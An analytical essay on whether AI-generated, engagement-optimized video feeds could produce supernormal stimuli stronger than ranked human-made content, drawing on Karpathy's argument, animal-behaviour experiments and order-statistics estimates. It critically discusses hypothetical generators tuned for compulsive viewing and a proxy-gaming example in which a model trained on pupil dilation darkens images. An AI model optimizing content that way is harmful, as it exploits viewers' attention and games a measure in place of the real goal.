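# Can AI-generated feeds produce supernormal stimuli that ranking systems could not?

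## What the question asks, and the argument that generation changes the answer

A recommendation feed such as TikTok's chooses among videos that people have already made, whereas a generative AI model can make a new one when a viewer arrives. Some critics, and some of the engineers who built the technology, think a platform that generates its own videos and adjusts them according to how people react could make videos that hold viewers more strongly than any it could have chosen from existing ones.

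The term "supernormal stimulus" comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. It means an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved or was learned. An essay by the market-research firm Emerj gives the example of the Australian jewel beetle, whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles instead of females. The essay also counts pornography, social media and video games as supernormal stimuli for people, and all three are older than generative AI. If that is right, digital media already contain such stimuli, and the open question is whether AI generation can produce stronger ones.

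"Response" includes both liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but someone can want to keep scrolling through a feed they stopped enjoying half an hour ago. Platforms observe neither directly. They record engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Engagement probably tracks wanting more closely than liking.

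The timing of rewards matters as well as their quality. The think tank CFG cites behavioural research in which unpredictable rewards, like those from a slot machine, strengthen habits especially well, and it says feeds work the same way when engaging videos appear at irregular intervals. A platform could therefore raise return visits without making any single clip more appealing, so a rise in viewing hours on a generative feed would not by itself show that the clips were supernormal or that viewers were addicted. In Pondering AI's podcast interview *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari*, Mahari notes that definitions of addiction usually require both a recurring behaviour and negative consequences.

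### Choosing from an inventory and adding to it

To build a ranked feed, software first pulls a set of candidates from an index of what is on the platform. A model then uses the viewer's past behaviour to predict how they would react to each candidate, such as whether they would watch to the end, press "like" or send the clip to a friend. The software combines those predictions into one score per item, sorts the candidates by score and serves the top ones. The viewer's response becomes data for the next round of predictions. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI in the creative industries, calls this general pattern "index-retrieve-then-rank", its usual name in search.

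Let *I* be the inventory, the finite set of existing items, and let *s(u, i)* be the strength of viewer *u*'s response to item *i*. A perfect ranking system would serve the item with the highest *s(u, i)* in *I*. Better predictions bring the feed closer to that maximum, but the maximum rises only when somebody adds an item that draws a stronger response.

With a generative model, the platform no longer has to choose from a fixed list. The model turns an instruction *z*, such as a prompt, into a new item *G(z)*, and the platform can search for the *z* that maximizes *s(u, G(z))*. The limit is now whatever the model can depict, which includes a great deal that nobody has filmed. This limit need not be higher in practice, since a generator that makes a million mediocre clips has a lower maximum than an inventory with one superb clip. The platform also still has to find out what the viewer responds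 to.

Much AI content does not use this freedom systematically. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms* describes people who mass-produce AI clips, often in seconds or minutes each, and post them to Instagram. One reel, of a bizarre creature changing shape in a shopping mall, had 362 million views. "Slop" is the common derogatory term for such clips. 404 Media's *The Hyperpersonalized AI Slop Silo Machine Is Here* forecasts that they will become so specific that existing algorithms can match every viewer with something made for their niche. In both cases, an ordinary ranking system still chooses what each viewer sees, but from a much larger inventory.

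*Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Google patent filing for "My Channel", a channel of videos generated from a viewer's profile, watch history and favourite genres, with the viewer as protagonist and advertisements inserted. In one sample prompt, a cricket fan might appear in the stands cheering for India. Companies often patent things they never build, so Google may not make this one. A model that imitates a viewer's favourite videos personalizes its output by guessing from past behaviour, but it optimizes in a closed loop only if the viewer's measured reactions to the generated videos change what it makes next.

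### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy made the best-known case for the closed loop in a post on X in June 2025. He helped lead OpenAI in its early years (Fortune, 2025) and had been Tesla's senior director of AI. *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reproduces his reasoning at length.

Karpathy begins with the existing system, in which a platform that wants to keep someone's attention has to get people to make videos, which is expensive. These creators learn what audiences like, and ranking algorithms learn which videos to show each person. He calls the combination a "very, very poor optimizer", an optimizer being any process that searches for a higher score. He grants that TikTok is already "pretty decent" at holding people's attention, but thinks it is nowhere near what is possible in principle. One plausible reason is that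 a creator sees a view count for a whole video, has to guess which feature earned the views, and has to film another video to test the guess.

A video model such as Google's Veo 3, by contrast, generates its output with a neural network, and Karpathy's central point is that this process is differentiable. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Because each operation is smooth, a computer can calculate how a slight change in each parameter would alter the output. If the output is given a score that is also smooth, the computer can calculate which direction of change would improve the score. Gradient descent takes a small step in that direction, recalculates, and steps again, which no one can do with a community of human video makers.

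Karpathy concludes that a developer can optimize videos for any objective, such as engagement, clicks on advertisements, or even the dilation of the viewer's pupils. He adds a much less technically demanding fallback, in which the model's parameters stay fixed and people or AI systems keep revising the prompts. He says this search alone "may be a strong enough optimizer". Anyone with a video model and viewing statistics can try this, and the slop makers on Instagram arguably do it by hand already.

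A similar forecast, called "hyperslop", relies on A/B testing, in which a platform shows two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and keeps the one that does better. A music or video service would connect its generator to software that adjusts the generator's settings. Some settings would have a plain meaning, such as colour saturation or cuteness, and others would be numbers inside the model that nobody can interpret. When an adjustment reliably raised engagement, the platform would keep it and start another test. Each subgroup could have its own optimizer, as could each individual if content becomes cheap enough. The precedent is YouTube thumbnails, where, according to the forecast, years of such testing have produced the familiar staring, open-mouthed faces.

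Tuning clips to a group is statistically easier than tuning them to one person. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² viewings of each version. A tweak that lengthens watch time by 0.05 standard deviations therefore needs about 6,400 viewings per version. A large platform collects those almost at once. One person who watches 200 clips a day would need about two months to test a single tweak, and their tastes may have changed by then. A personal optimizer would therefore have to rely mostly on data from similar viewers, as ranking systems also do.

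Others have raised the same worry. According to Emerj's essay, Aditya Ramesh, who created OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, fears an AI-generated platform like TikTok, optimized for engagement and time in the app. Khraishi et al. (2025), in *Real-Time Hyper-Personalized Generative AI Should Be Regulated*, emphasize speed. They argue that once new content can follow a user's reaction within seconds, a model can tailor its output on the fly, and a business that profits from engagement will use this to drive compulsive consumption. Theirs is a position paper that bases its prediction about generated content on clinical observations of social media addiction and on neuroscience.

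### What the argument needs

Karpathy's reasoning is mainly about the power of a search method. To get from there to content with an unprecedented hold on people, four further things have to be true:

1. People's responses keep rising as content moves beyond the natural range.
2. Ranking, together with the creators who learn from it, has not already got there.
3. The generator receives a signal about people's reactions that is good enough to steer by.
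4. The pull lasts.

The claim about rising responses is about people, so facts about neural networks can't establish it. If appeal levels off just past the best existing videos, even a superb optimizer will reach the plateau quickly and stay there. The beetle's response to the bottle shows that an artificial object can provoke a stronger response than the natural trigger does, and controlled experiments with gulls and model eggs show the same. These examples don't show how much stronger a human viewer's interest in short videos could become, and Karpathy offers his view on that as an opinion.

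It is just as uncertain whether ranking has already used up that room. The Algorithmic Bridge supposes that AI video could raise young people's watch time from 3 hours a day to 12, and that a dedicated network could make something 10 or 100 times more addictive than anything a person can now think of. It gives no measurement for either figure, and the two don't fit together well, because 12 hours is the essay's own estimate of a young person's free time, so watch time could at most quadruple. A hundredfold increase would have to be in something else, perhaps the difficulty of stopping, and the essay does not say how to measure that.

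Getting a training signal from viewers is harder than the post makes it sound. The video model is differentiable but the viewer is not, so nobody can calculate how a teenager's watch time would change with the colour of one pixel. A developer has to either train a second network to predict the viewer's reaction and optimize against its predictions, or test many variations on real people and estimate which changes help. In the first case, gradient descent improves a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and the proxy can be wrong. Pupil dilation, for example, is attractive because it can be measured from moment to moment instead of once per clip. But pupils also widen in dim light, so a generator trained on dilation alone could raise its score by darkening the picture.

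Some evidence on whether the pull lasts comes from ordinary short video. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) analysed large-scale user data and found severe addiction patterns, but it also found that similarity of content is a primary driver of fatigue. A generator that keeps repeating one successful formula may therefore tire its viewers. That problem may be temporary, though. The paper suggests that platforms could use its simulated viewers to detect saturation points and schedule content so that people stay without burning out. A generative feed could in principle optimize for variety too.

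### Three meanings of "could not"

People often have different comparisons in mind when they discuss whether generated content does what a ranking system could not.

A generated item passes the natural test if it draws a stronger response than its natural counterpart, as when a synthetic face is compared with real faces. This is the test in the definition of a supernormal stimulus. The item passes the inventory test if it draws a stronger response than the best existing item a ranking system could have served to the same person. It passes the creator test if it draws a stronger response than what human creators, learning from a ranking system over time, would have produced. The result of this last comparison can change over time, because creators keep studying what works while the generator improves.

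Passing the natural test is weak evidence of passing the others, because human makers pass it too. If pornography and video games are supernormal stimuli, people made them without a generative model, and ranking systems can already serve them.

An item can also pass the inventory test and fail the natural one. Suppose a child would love to see a video of their own father performing the latest dance craze. No such video exists, so a generated one could easily beat everything on the platform for that child, but it might still be a weaker experience than watching the father dance in the kitchen. A feed full of such clips would hold people better than a ranked feed without containing anything supernormal. The answer to the full question is yes only if generated content can be stronger than both the natural thing and anything a ranking system could have selected.

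The usual evidence for AI content's appeal doesn't show this. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports that in multiple studies, people rated AI-generated content above human-produced content. But AI content can have a higher average rating than a sample of human work even if the best human work beats all of it, and a ranking system serves the items that score near the top, not the average ones. The reel with 362 million views is even weaker evidence. It shows that a ranking system will spread an AI clip very widely, but not how the same viewers would have responded to the best alternative.

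Cost complicates the creator test. The father could have filmed his dance, but it was not worth the trouble for an audience of one. If generated content wins here because it is cheaper to make, "could not" means "would not have paid for". Lower costs can also lead platforms to adopt generated content that is no more appealing. Capital Brief's *The algorithm doesn’t need us anymore* argues that platforms can now fill feeds with content they control and do not have to pay creators for. A company might find that worthwhile even if viewers liked the result slightly less, so the launch of generative feeds such as OpenAI's Sora and Meta's Vibes is not in itself evidence that generated video holds people better. Karpathy's claim is about strength, so to support it, a generated video would have to beat what skilled people would have made for the same viewer with a comparable budget and the same knowledge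 of the viewer's reactions.

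## How animals and people respond to exaggerated stimuli

Karpathy's argument depends on people's responses continuing to rise as content moves beyond the natural range. Ethologists have looked for this pattern in animals since the 1930s and found it in many species, from moths to geese. The size of the effect varies a lot, though, and experimenters who tested a whole range of exaggerations often found that the response peaked and then fell.

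Exaggeration can work because an animal often reacts to a few features of an object and ignores the rest. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen called these features "sign stimuli" and collected examples in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948). A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is still brown. Male sticklebacks, which have red bellies in spring, attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than models without the red, however lifelike. An experimenter can therefore build a model with only a few of the animal's features and exaggerate them.

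### Gull chicks and the red rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. When a chick pecks at the patch, the parent regurgitates food. In an early test that Tinbergen describes, two chicks pecked 66 times at a stuffed head with the red patch and 26 times at one whose patch the experimenter had painted yellow.

In a 1950 study, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of model heads, changing the features slightly from one model to the next. Some models with a long, narrow bill drew unusually strong pecking. The most effective object, a slender, pointed red rod with three white bands near the tip, hardly looked like a gull.

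Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith did so in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009), which studied a closely related species on the island of Flat Holm. The chicks in the main comparisons had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. Three of the experiments included both the rod and an ordinary cardboard model of an adult's head.

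| Chicks tested | Pecks at the rod in 30 seconds | Pecks at the model head in 30 seconds | Advantage of the rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 21.7 | 17.1 | 27% |
| 22 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 101% |
| 22 | 22.0 | 20.1 | 9% (not statistically significant) |

The supernormal effect is real, but its size is hard to estimate. Pecking at the rod barely changed between experiments, while pecking at the ordinary head nearly doubled. A researcher who had run only the second experiment would report that the rod is twice as strong a stimulus as the ordinary head, but might have reported no effect after running only the third.

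The second experiment also shows which features matter, because Ross-Smith added them to the model head one at a time. White stripes raised the count from 10.4 pecks to 17.1 and a red bill raised it to 13.9, but making the bill longer or thinner did almost nothing. The four gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5, as if the effects were simply additive. But in the third experiment, where the models combined three features at a time, a long, red, striped bill already drew as many pecks as the rod. Ross-Smith thinks that once enough of the features are present, the chick is pecking near its maximum. This doesn't explain why the plain head also drew so many pecks in the third experiment.

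In another test, Ross-Smith varied only diameter, giving 54 chicks rods of seven sizes from 1 to 12 mm. The chicks averaged 13.3 pecks at the 1 mm rod, 18.6 at the 3 and 4.5 mm rods, and 15.7 at the 12 mm rod. Thinner rods therefore drew more pecks only down to about 3 mm, perhaps because chicks have trouble seeing or hitting anything narrower.

It is less clear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and thin. Ross-Smith built a model of that view, but it drew no more pecks than the ordinary side view. The rod may instead resemble a worm. In earlier research, gull chicks called to models of heads but were relatively quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously, which suggests that they took the rods for food. If so, the rod should be compared with a worm rather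 than a parent's bill. The natural test depends on knowing the natural counterpart, which is uncertain even in this textbook case.

A typical natural stimulus is also less effective than the best one. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks' begging varies strongly with the size of the spot, even within its natural range. The rod was tested against one standard head, so its advantage over the most effective real parent may be smaller. Comparisons of generated videos with average human-made ones have the same weakness.

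Exaggerated stimuli can also affect behaviour that takes much more effort than a chick's pecking. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers changed the size of the red spot on one member of each pair of yellow-legged gulls and measured how hard its partner worked to feed the chicks. Partners of birds with enlarged spots put in twice as much effort as partners in the other groups.

### What Tinbergen's records showed

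Tinbergen's account of the gull chicks changed over many retellings. Leiden University still has a summary of the data from his first experiment, which used cardboard heads with patches of different colours. The biologist Carel ten Cate compared this summary with Tinbergen's publications and found that the later accounts had drifted further and further from the data, according to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate.

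The main discrepancy concerns the colour red. In the original data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Tinbergen later blamed his method, because he had shown the red model more often than the others and the chicks may have grown tired of it. He adjusted the figures to correct for this, and later descriptions presented an experiment he had never carried out. In the magazine article *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, Tinbergen (1955) wrote that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects within reach. He illustrated this with a letter from a ten-year-old girl about a young gull that had pecked hard at the red scab on her sister's knee.

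ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched head more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, it was not the favourite. When they showed every head equally often, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess was right, then, although he had reported it as a result.

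The replication concerned the natural red patch, so it isn't evidence for or against the red rod, for which Ross-Smith's tests are better evidence. It also found that showing chicks the red head more often caused a disproportionate decline in their interest in it. Ross-Smith saw a general decline too. In one experiment, chicks pecked less at the third model they saw than at the first, regardless of which model it was. A strong stimulus can quickly lose its advantage when repeated, much as viewers in the short-video data tired of similar clips.

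### Eggs and butterflies

Birds that nest on the ground will roll a stray egg back into the nest, and gulls do the same with many other objects. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, used this behaviour to measure their preferences. He made about two hundred fake eggs, including glass, square, gigantic and unusually patterned ones, and swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, size and shape mattered far more than colour or spots. Gulls did not want flat or square eggs, but they tried hard to retrieve a big egg with rounded corners.

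Markings do have some effect. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* cites a 1937 experiment in which ringed plovers preferred dummy eggs with black speckles on white to their own, which have dark brown speckles on light brown. In Baerends's choice tests, gulls consistently chose the lighter of two plain grey eggs but did not reliably prefer pure white. Small songbirds with pale blue, grey-speckled eggs chose to sit on bright blue dummies with black polka dots, even though these were so large that the birds kept sliding off, which defeated the purpose of incubation.

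The German zoologist Dietrich Magnus tested how male silver-washed fritillary butterflies respond to movement. The males look for females partly by the flashing of their orange and brown wings. Magnus replaced the female with a rotating, brown-striped cylinder about the size of a butterfly, whose speed set the rate of flashing. Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* reports that the cylinder aroused males more than a live female did. Ross-Smith's summary also describes flashing faster than a female's as a supernormal stimulus.

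This response must have a ceiling, because once the cylinder turns too fast for the male's eye to separate the stripes, he sees a uniform tint and more speed makes no difference. Textbooks usually report that the males' interest kept rising until roughly that point. If so, the limit was in the butterfly's eye and not in its preference, which makes this the best animal example of a response that keeps rising. But neither Barrett nor Ross-Smith gives the measurements at intermediate speeds, which are needed to distinguish a steady climb from an early plateau.

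### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. In a typical experiment, a trainer rewards a pigeon for pecking at a key lit in one colour, but not for pecking at a key lit in a slightly different colour. When the trainer later tests a range of colours, the pigeon often shows an effect called peak shift, in which it pecks most at a colour that never earned a reward. This colour lies beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

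The classic explanation comes from the psychologists Kenneth Spence and Clark Hull. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and fades as stimuli become less similar to it. Lack of reward creates a tendency to hold back that is strongest at the unrewarded stimulus and fades in the same way. The animal's response to any stimulus depends on the first tendency minus the second.

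For example, let *x* be the position of a colour on some scale, with the rewarded colour at 0 and the unrewarded colour at −1. Let the inhibition be half as strong as the excitation. The response is then

*R(x)* = exp(−*x*²/2) − 0.5 · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2).

At the rewarded colour, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5 × 0.607, so *R* is about 0.697. Moving to the right loses a little excitation, because the first curve is nearly flat at its top, but it loses inhibition faster, because the second curve is steep there. The two effects balance when

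*x* = 0.5 · (*x* + 1) · exp(−(*x* + 0.5)),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.29. At that point *R* is 0.958 − 0.217, or about 0.741. The pigeon's favourite colour has moved by almost a third of the distance between the two training colours, but its response there is only about 6% stronger than at the rewarded colour.

The 6% depends on the numbers chosen. If the inhibition is 90% as strong as the excitation, the peak moves to about 0.50 and is 30% higher than the response at the rewarded colour, but its height falls to 0.59. However strong the inhibition, *R* can never exceed 1, the response to the rewarded colour without inhibition. In this model, learning to tell two stimuli apart changes which one draws the strongest response but doesn't raise the maximum. Real animals, however, sometimes respond more strongly after such training than before it, which psychologists call behavioural contrast.

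Experiments confirm peak shift, but their results differ on how its size depends on the similarity of the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. In Hanson's 1959 study, pigeons earned rewards for pecking at light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and their peak response shifted further from 550 when the unrewarded wavelength was closer to 550. *Generalization of color by chickens* reports the opposite in poultry chicks, whose responses shifted less after they learned a fine distinction than after a coarse one. Peak shift also occurs outside the laboratory. Zebra finches learn from their parents what each sex looks like, and males prefer a beak colour even further from their father's than their mother's is.

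### Rearranging a stimulus and turning it up

Whether exaggeration yields 6% or much more seems to depend on the kind of change. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including people, and found two main patterns.

Some changes to a stimulus leave the total amount of stimulation about the same. When a light goes from green to yellow, for example, some receptor cells in the eye become more active and others less. Responses along such a dimension form a bell-shaped curve that peaks close to the familiar stimulus, at a level not much higher than the response to that stimulus. Other changes raise or lower the total, as when a sound gets louder. Along these intensity dimensions, responses often keep rising, and some unfamiliar stimuli draw considerably stronger responses than the familiar one.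 The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation, so the same two patterns should apply whether an animal evolved its preference or learned it.

An earlier model by Ghirlanda and Enquist shows why the two kinds of change might differ. It represents a stimulus as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the activity of each receptor cell. Multiplying two stimuli's activities cell by cell and adding up the results gives their overlap. An animal should respond more strongly the more a new stimulus overlaps with the rewarded one and the less it overlaps with the unrewarded one.

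A single cell that responds to loudness might have an activity of 0.6 for the rewarded sound and 0.3 for the unrewarded one. A new sound with activity *v* then scores 0.6*v* − 0.3*v*, or 0.3*v*. The rewarded sound scores 0.18, and a louder sound with an activity of 0.9 scores 0.27, which is 50% more. The score keeps rising with loudness until the cell reaches its maximum activity of 1. The score predicts which sound the animal will prefer, but not exactly how much more it will respond.

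Colour works differently in the model. A light overlaps with itself at least as much as with any light of a different colour but equal total strength. A new colour therefore cannot draw a stronger response than the rewarded one unless an unrewarded colour is close enough to the rewarded colour to shift the peak response away from it.

Animals sometimes respond more strongly to a less intense stimulus. In one experiment, rats learned to respond to one of two noises, at 78 and 87 decibels. When the quieter noise was rewarded, the rats responded more as the noise became quieter. Responses increase in the direction from the unrewarded stimulus to the rewarded one. Male grayling butterflies similarly chased darker dummies more than lighter ones.

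*Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls a preference open-ended if it shows no decrease within the interval considered. A preference that "keeps rising" across the range tested might therefore peak in a wider one.

In a video feed, brightness and loudness are clearly intensity dimensions, while colour is mixed. Changing a hue rearranges stimulation, but making it more vivid moves it steadily away from grey, which probably works more like raising intensity. Cutting speed also resembles intensity, because faster cuts bring more sudden changes per second, until a viewer can no longer recognize one shot before the next arrives. Magnus's cylinder had a similar limit.

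Widening the eyes or narrowing the jaw seems closer to rearranging a face, because it changes the proportions without adding much stimulation overall. The most attractive possible face would therefore probably be near the familiar range and only a little more attractive than the most attractive real faces. Some neurons may not fit this pattern, since researchers have made synthetic images that activate particular neurons more strongly than natural photographs do.

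Warmth in a chatbot's replies could be either. A developer can always add more compliments, as if raising the intensity, but a listener also judges whether the praise is sincere, and too much of it seems insincere. Stories are harder to classify. One could count plot twists or deaths per episode, but a twist works because of its relation to what came before. Applying Ghirlanda and Enquist's model to a plot is at best an analogy, since by their own account it struggles even with tilted lines. Pigeons treat these much as they treat colours, although the lines hardly differ in the way the model requires.

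The dimensions where responses keep rising are mostly ones that people can already take to their limits. Any editor can increase the saturation, raise the volume or cut faster, and if viewers respond, ranking will spread the result. An AI generator has no obvious advantage on these dimensions, because screens, loudspeakers and eyes have the same limits whoever makes the video.

An AI generator might do better by combining many small rearrangements. If twenty independent features of a video could each be tuned for a 6% gain and the gains added up, the total would be 120%, and no human maker could test that many features at once. The gull chick experiments give some support to the idea that gains add up, since the separate effects of the rod's features summed to almost exactly its total effect. But the third experiment also showed the gains running out, since the rod, with all four features,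 did no better than a bill with three of them.

### When the receiver starts to refuse

The effect of exaggerated stimuli is also limited when responding harms the animal and the animal can evolve a defence. Cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, such as reed warblers. The cuckoo chick's begging calls sound like a whole brood of warblers, so the foster parents bring it more food.

In a 2001 model, Holen and colleagues examined how far a parasite can take this exaggeration. A louder or brighter signal brings more food, but it also makes the parasite easier to recognize. Above a certain threshold, hosts can use the signal to identify and reject the parasite. In the stable outcome, parasites signal below the threshold and hosts accept them. The threshold depends on how widespread parasitism is.

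Suppose a fraction *p* of the chicks with a very strong signal are parasites. A host that rejects such a chick gains *b* if it is a parasite and loses *c* if it is the host's own. Rejection is the better choice when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If both errors are equally harmful, hosts should start rejecting once more than half of the chicks with that signal are parasites. When parasites are rare, a strong signal usually comes from a healthy chick of the host's own, so it makes sense to feed it.

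Viewers of generated content may similarly learn to treat a certain glossy look, or a staring, open-mouthed thumbnail, as a sign that a video is worthless, and skip it although it still catches their eye. They can learn this within weeks, whereas warblers need generations. But a platform that measures skips can reduce the exaggeration until people stop skipping. The model predicts that the most successful content will not look very exaggerated, because the most exaggerated versions are the easiest to spot. It does not predict how much time people would spend with content exaggerated to just below the point where they would skip it.

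### From animals to people

Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, made the best-known case that people are as vulnerable to exaggerated stimuli as Tinbergen's birds. She argues that human instincts developed for life on the savannah, where sugar, fat and potential mates were scarce, and that we now surround ourselves with exaggerated versions of all three. Her examples include sugary drinks, French fries, stuffed animals with huge eyes, pornography, television and "diatribes about menacing enemies". She considers the concept of the supernormal stimulus to be ethology's most valuable contribution to understanding modern problems. She also thinks that people, unlike birds, can use their large brains to notice when a stimulus is exploiting an instinct and override it.

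The argument works better for some of these examples than for others. A sugary drink has a plausible natural counterpart in ripe fruit, and researchers can vary its sugar concentration. Food companies have done this for decades, and people's liking usually peaks at an intermediate sweetness, which the industry calls the "bliss point", rather than continuing to rise. What television exaggerates is much less clear. Barrett argues that it exaggerates social cues such as laughter and smiling faces, but programmes also offer plots, information and a chance to rest, and someone who watches for the football scores may not be responding to exaggerated social cues.

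Costa and Corazza (2006) compared 776 portraits from across the history of art with photographs of people of the same sex and similar age, and found that the eyes and lips in the portraits were larger and rounder. They found the same exaggeration when 42 art students drew themselves, once with a mirror and once from memory. These results show that artists exaggerate these features, but the researchers didn't test whether viewers respond more strongly to the exaggerated faces than to real ones.

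Research on body shape does measure people's responses. In a study across several cultures, Doyle and Pazhoohi found that people rated surgically augmented breasts as more attractive than natural ones, whatever their size. If size made no difference, the preference presumably came from a change in shape. Using eye tracking, Pazhoohi and colleagues also found that women's figures can act as supernormal stimuli when the waist is even narrower, relative to the hips, than the ratio usually considered optimal. These are responses to artificial or exaggerated features, so they are closer to the gull experiments than anything about television is. But rating a body as more attractive, or looking at it for an extra second, is a much smaller response than using a feed for hours a day.

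A common objection to the extension is that writers apply the label without measuring a response curve. They see that something artificial is popular and harmful, find an instinct it might appeal to, and call it supernormal. Nearly any successful product qualifies by that method, and it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim. Price and convenience could explain much of the behaviour. For example, a person may eat more crisps than apples because crisps are in the cupboard and don't go off.

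The remedy is to vary one feature in steps, as Ross-Smith did with the rods, from the ordinary level to well beyond it, and record people's response at each step. Researchers have since done this with the warmth of AI companions. For short video, an experimenter could edit the same footage at six or seven cutting speeds, assign the versions to viewers at random, and measure how long they watch and whether they come back the next day. Comparing an ordinary version with only one exaggerated version is not enough, because a preference for the exaggerated one would not show whether the response was still rising at that speed or had already started to fall.

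## How far ranking can go when people make the content

Even if exaggerated videos hold viewers unusually well, a ranking system might find enough of them among the videos people have already uploaded. Whether it can depends on how many videos it can choose from, how accurately it predicts which ones will hold viewers, and how much creators learn from the results.

### The best of a large inventory

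Suppose at first that creators learn nothing, so the software only chooses from a fixed set of videos. Suppose also that the videos' appeal to one viewer follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure appeal in standard deviations above the average video. If the software always finds the best of *N* videos, the expected appeal of its choice is

*E(N)* = ∫ *x* · *N* · Φ(*x*)^(*N* − 1) · φ(*x*) d*x*.

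Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*)^(*N* − 1) is the probability that all the other videos fall below *x*. The formula includes the factor *N* because any of the *N* videos could be the best. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general version, which also covers the second best, the third best and so on.

The integral has no simple solution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) show in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* that (0.2069 · ln ln *N* + 0.942)⁴ approximates it very closely for up to 100 million items. The last row of this table applies the formula slightly beyond that range.

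| Videos in the inventory | Expected appeal of the best one | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 3.2 | |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 1.2 |

A thousandfold larger inventory adds so little because the bell curve falls off faster and faster. About one video in 32,000 is more than four standard deviations above the average, one in 3.5 million is above five, and one in a billion is above six. Getting from four to five therefore takes about 110 times as many videos, and from five to six nearly 300 times as many. The essayist Gwern points out that even a simple upper bound on the expected maximum shows these diminishing returns. The usual bound for *N* videos is √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average. Doubling an inventory of a million videos raises the expected best by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

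Greater volume alone does not easily make up for lower average appeal. If AI clips were on average two standard deviations less appealing than human-made videos, with the same spread, the best of a billion clips would have an expected appeal 4.1 standard deviations above the human-made average. The best of a million human-made videos would still have a higher expected appeal.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that appeal follows a bell curve. If appeal followed an exponential distribution, whose tail is much fatter, every thousandfold increase would add another 6.9 standard deviations, however large the inventory already was. If responses have a ceiling, as the gull chicks' pecking seemed to, a bigger inventory adds even less than the table suggests. It is hard to tell which of these is closer to the truth for short video. View counts are extremely unequal, but partly because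 of ranking and sharing, so they are weak evidence of how one viewer's responses vary. Many videos are also near-copies of others, so the effective inventory is smaller than the number of files.

### Knowing the viewer

A television channel has to show everyone the same programme, so it can only select for general appeal. Suppose viewers agree on half of the variance in appeal and the other half is personal taste. The most generally appealing of a million videos would score 3.4 standard deviations above average with a typical viewer, while a feed that predicted each viewer's taste perfectly would reach 4.9. That gain is almost as large as the gain from choosing among a million videos instead of a thousand. The channel would need hundreds of billions of videos to match the feed.

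No platform can predict appeal perfectly. Let *r* be the correlation between predicted and actual appeal. If both are normally distributed, videos predicted to be *z* standard deviations above average will actually average *rz*, so the top-ranked of *N* videos has an expected appeal of *r* · *E(N)*. With a million videos and an *r* of 0.5, that is 2.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.9 if prediction were perfect. Raising *r* to 0.62 would increase this as much as making the inventory a thousand times larger. These correlations are only illustrations, but they show how a platform could have a huge inventory and still be far below what better prediction could achieve.

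Platforms also miss some appealing videos because they limit computation. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a lightweight model first picks roughly 10 to 100 of the most relevant reels, and heavier models then make the final predictions. Suppose the first model picks 100 videos out of a million and its predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with actual appeal. Those 100 will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean in appeal. Even if the final model is perfect, the best video it can choose will be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, because the first model has probably filtered out the best ones.

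The software may also be predicting the wrong thing. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* reports that with a model that drew on user surveys, high survey ratings rose 5.4%, low ratings fell 6.84% and total engagement rose 5.2%. The surveys apparently provided information that clicks and watch time did not.

### Meta's gains from better ranking

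Meta, which owns Facebook and the text app Threads, keeps reporting that better ranking increases how much people use its apps, which suggests that its systems still miss a good deal of what people would watch or read. In January, Meta (2026) told investors that the previous quarter's optimizations had raised views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7%, and time spent on Threads by 20%. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the current systems "primitive compared to what will be possible soon".

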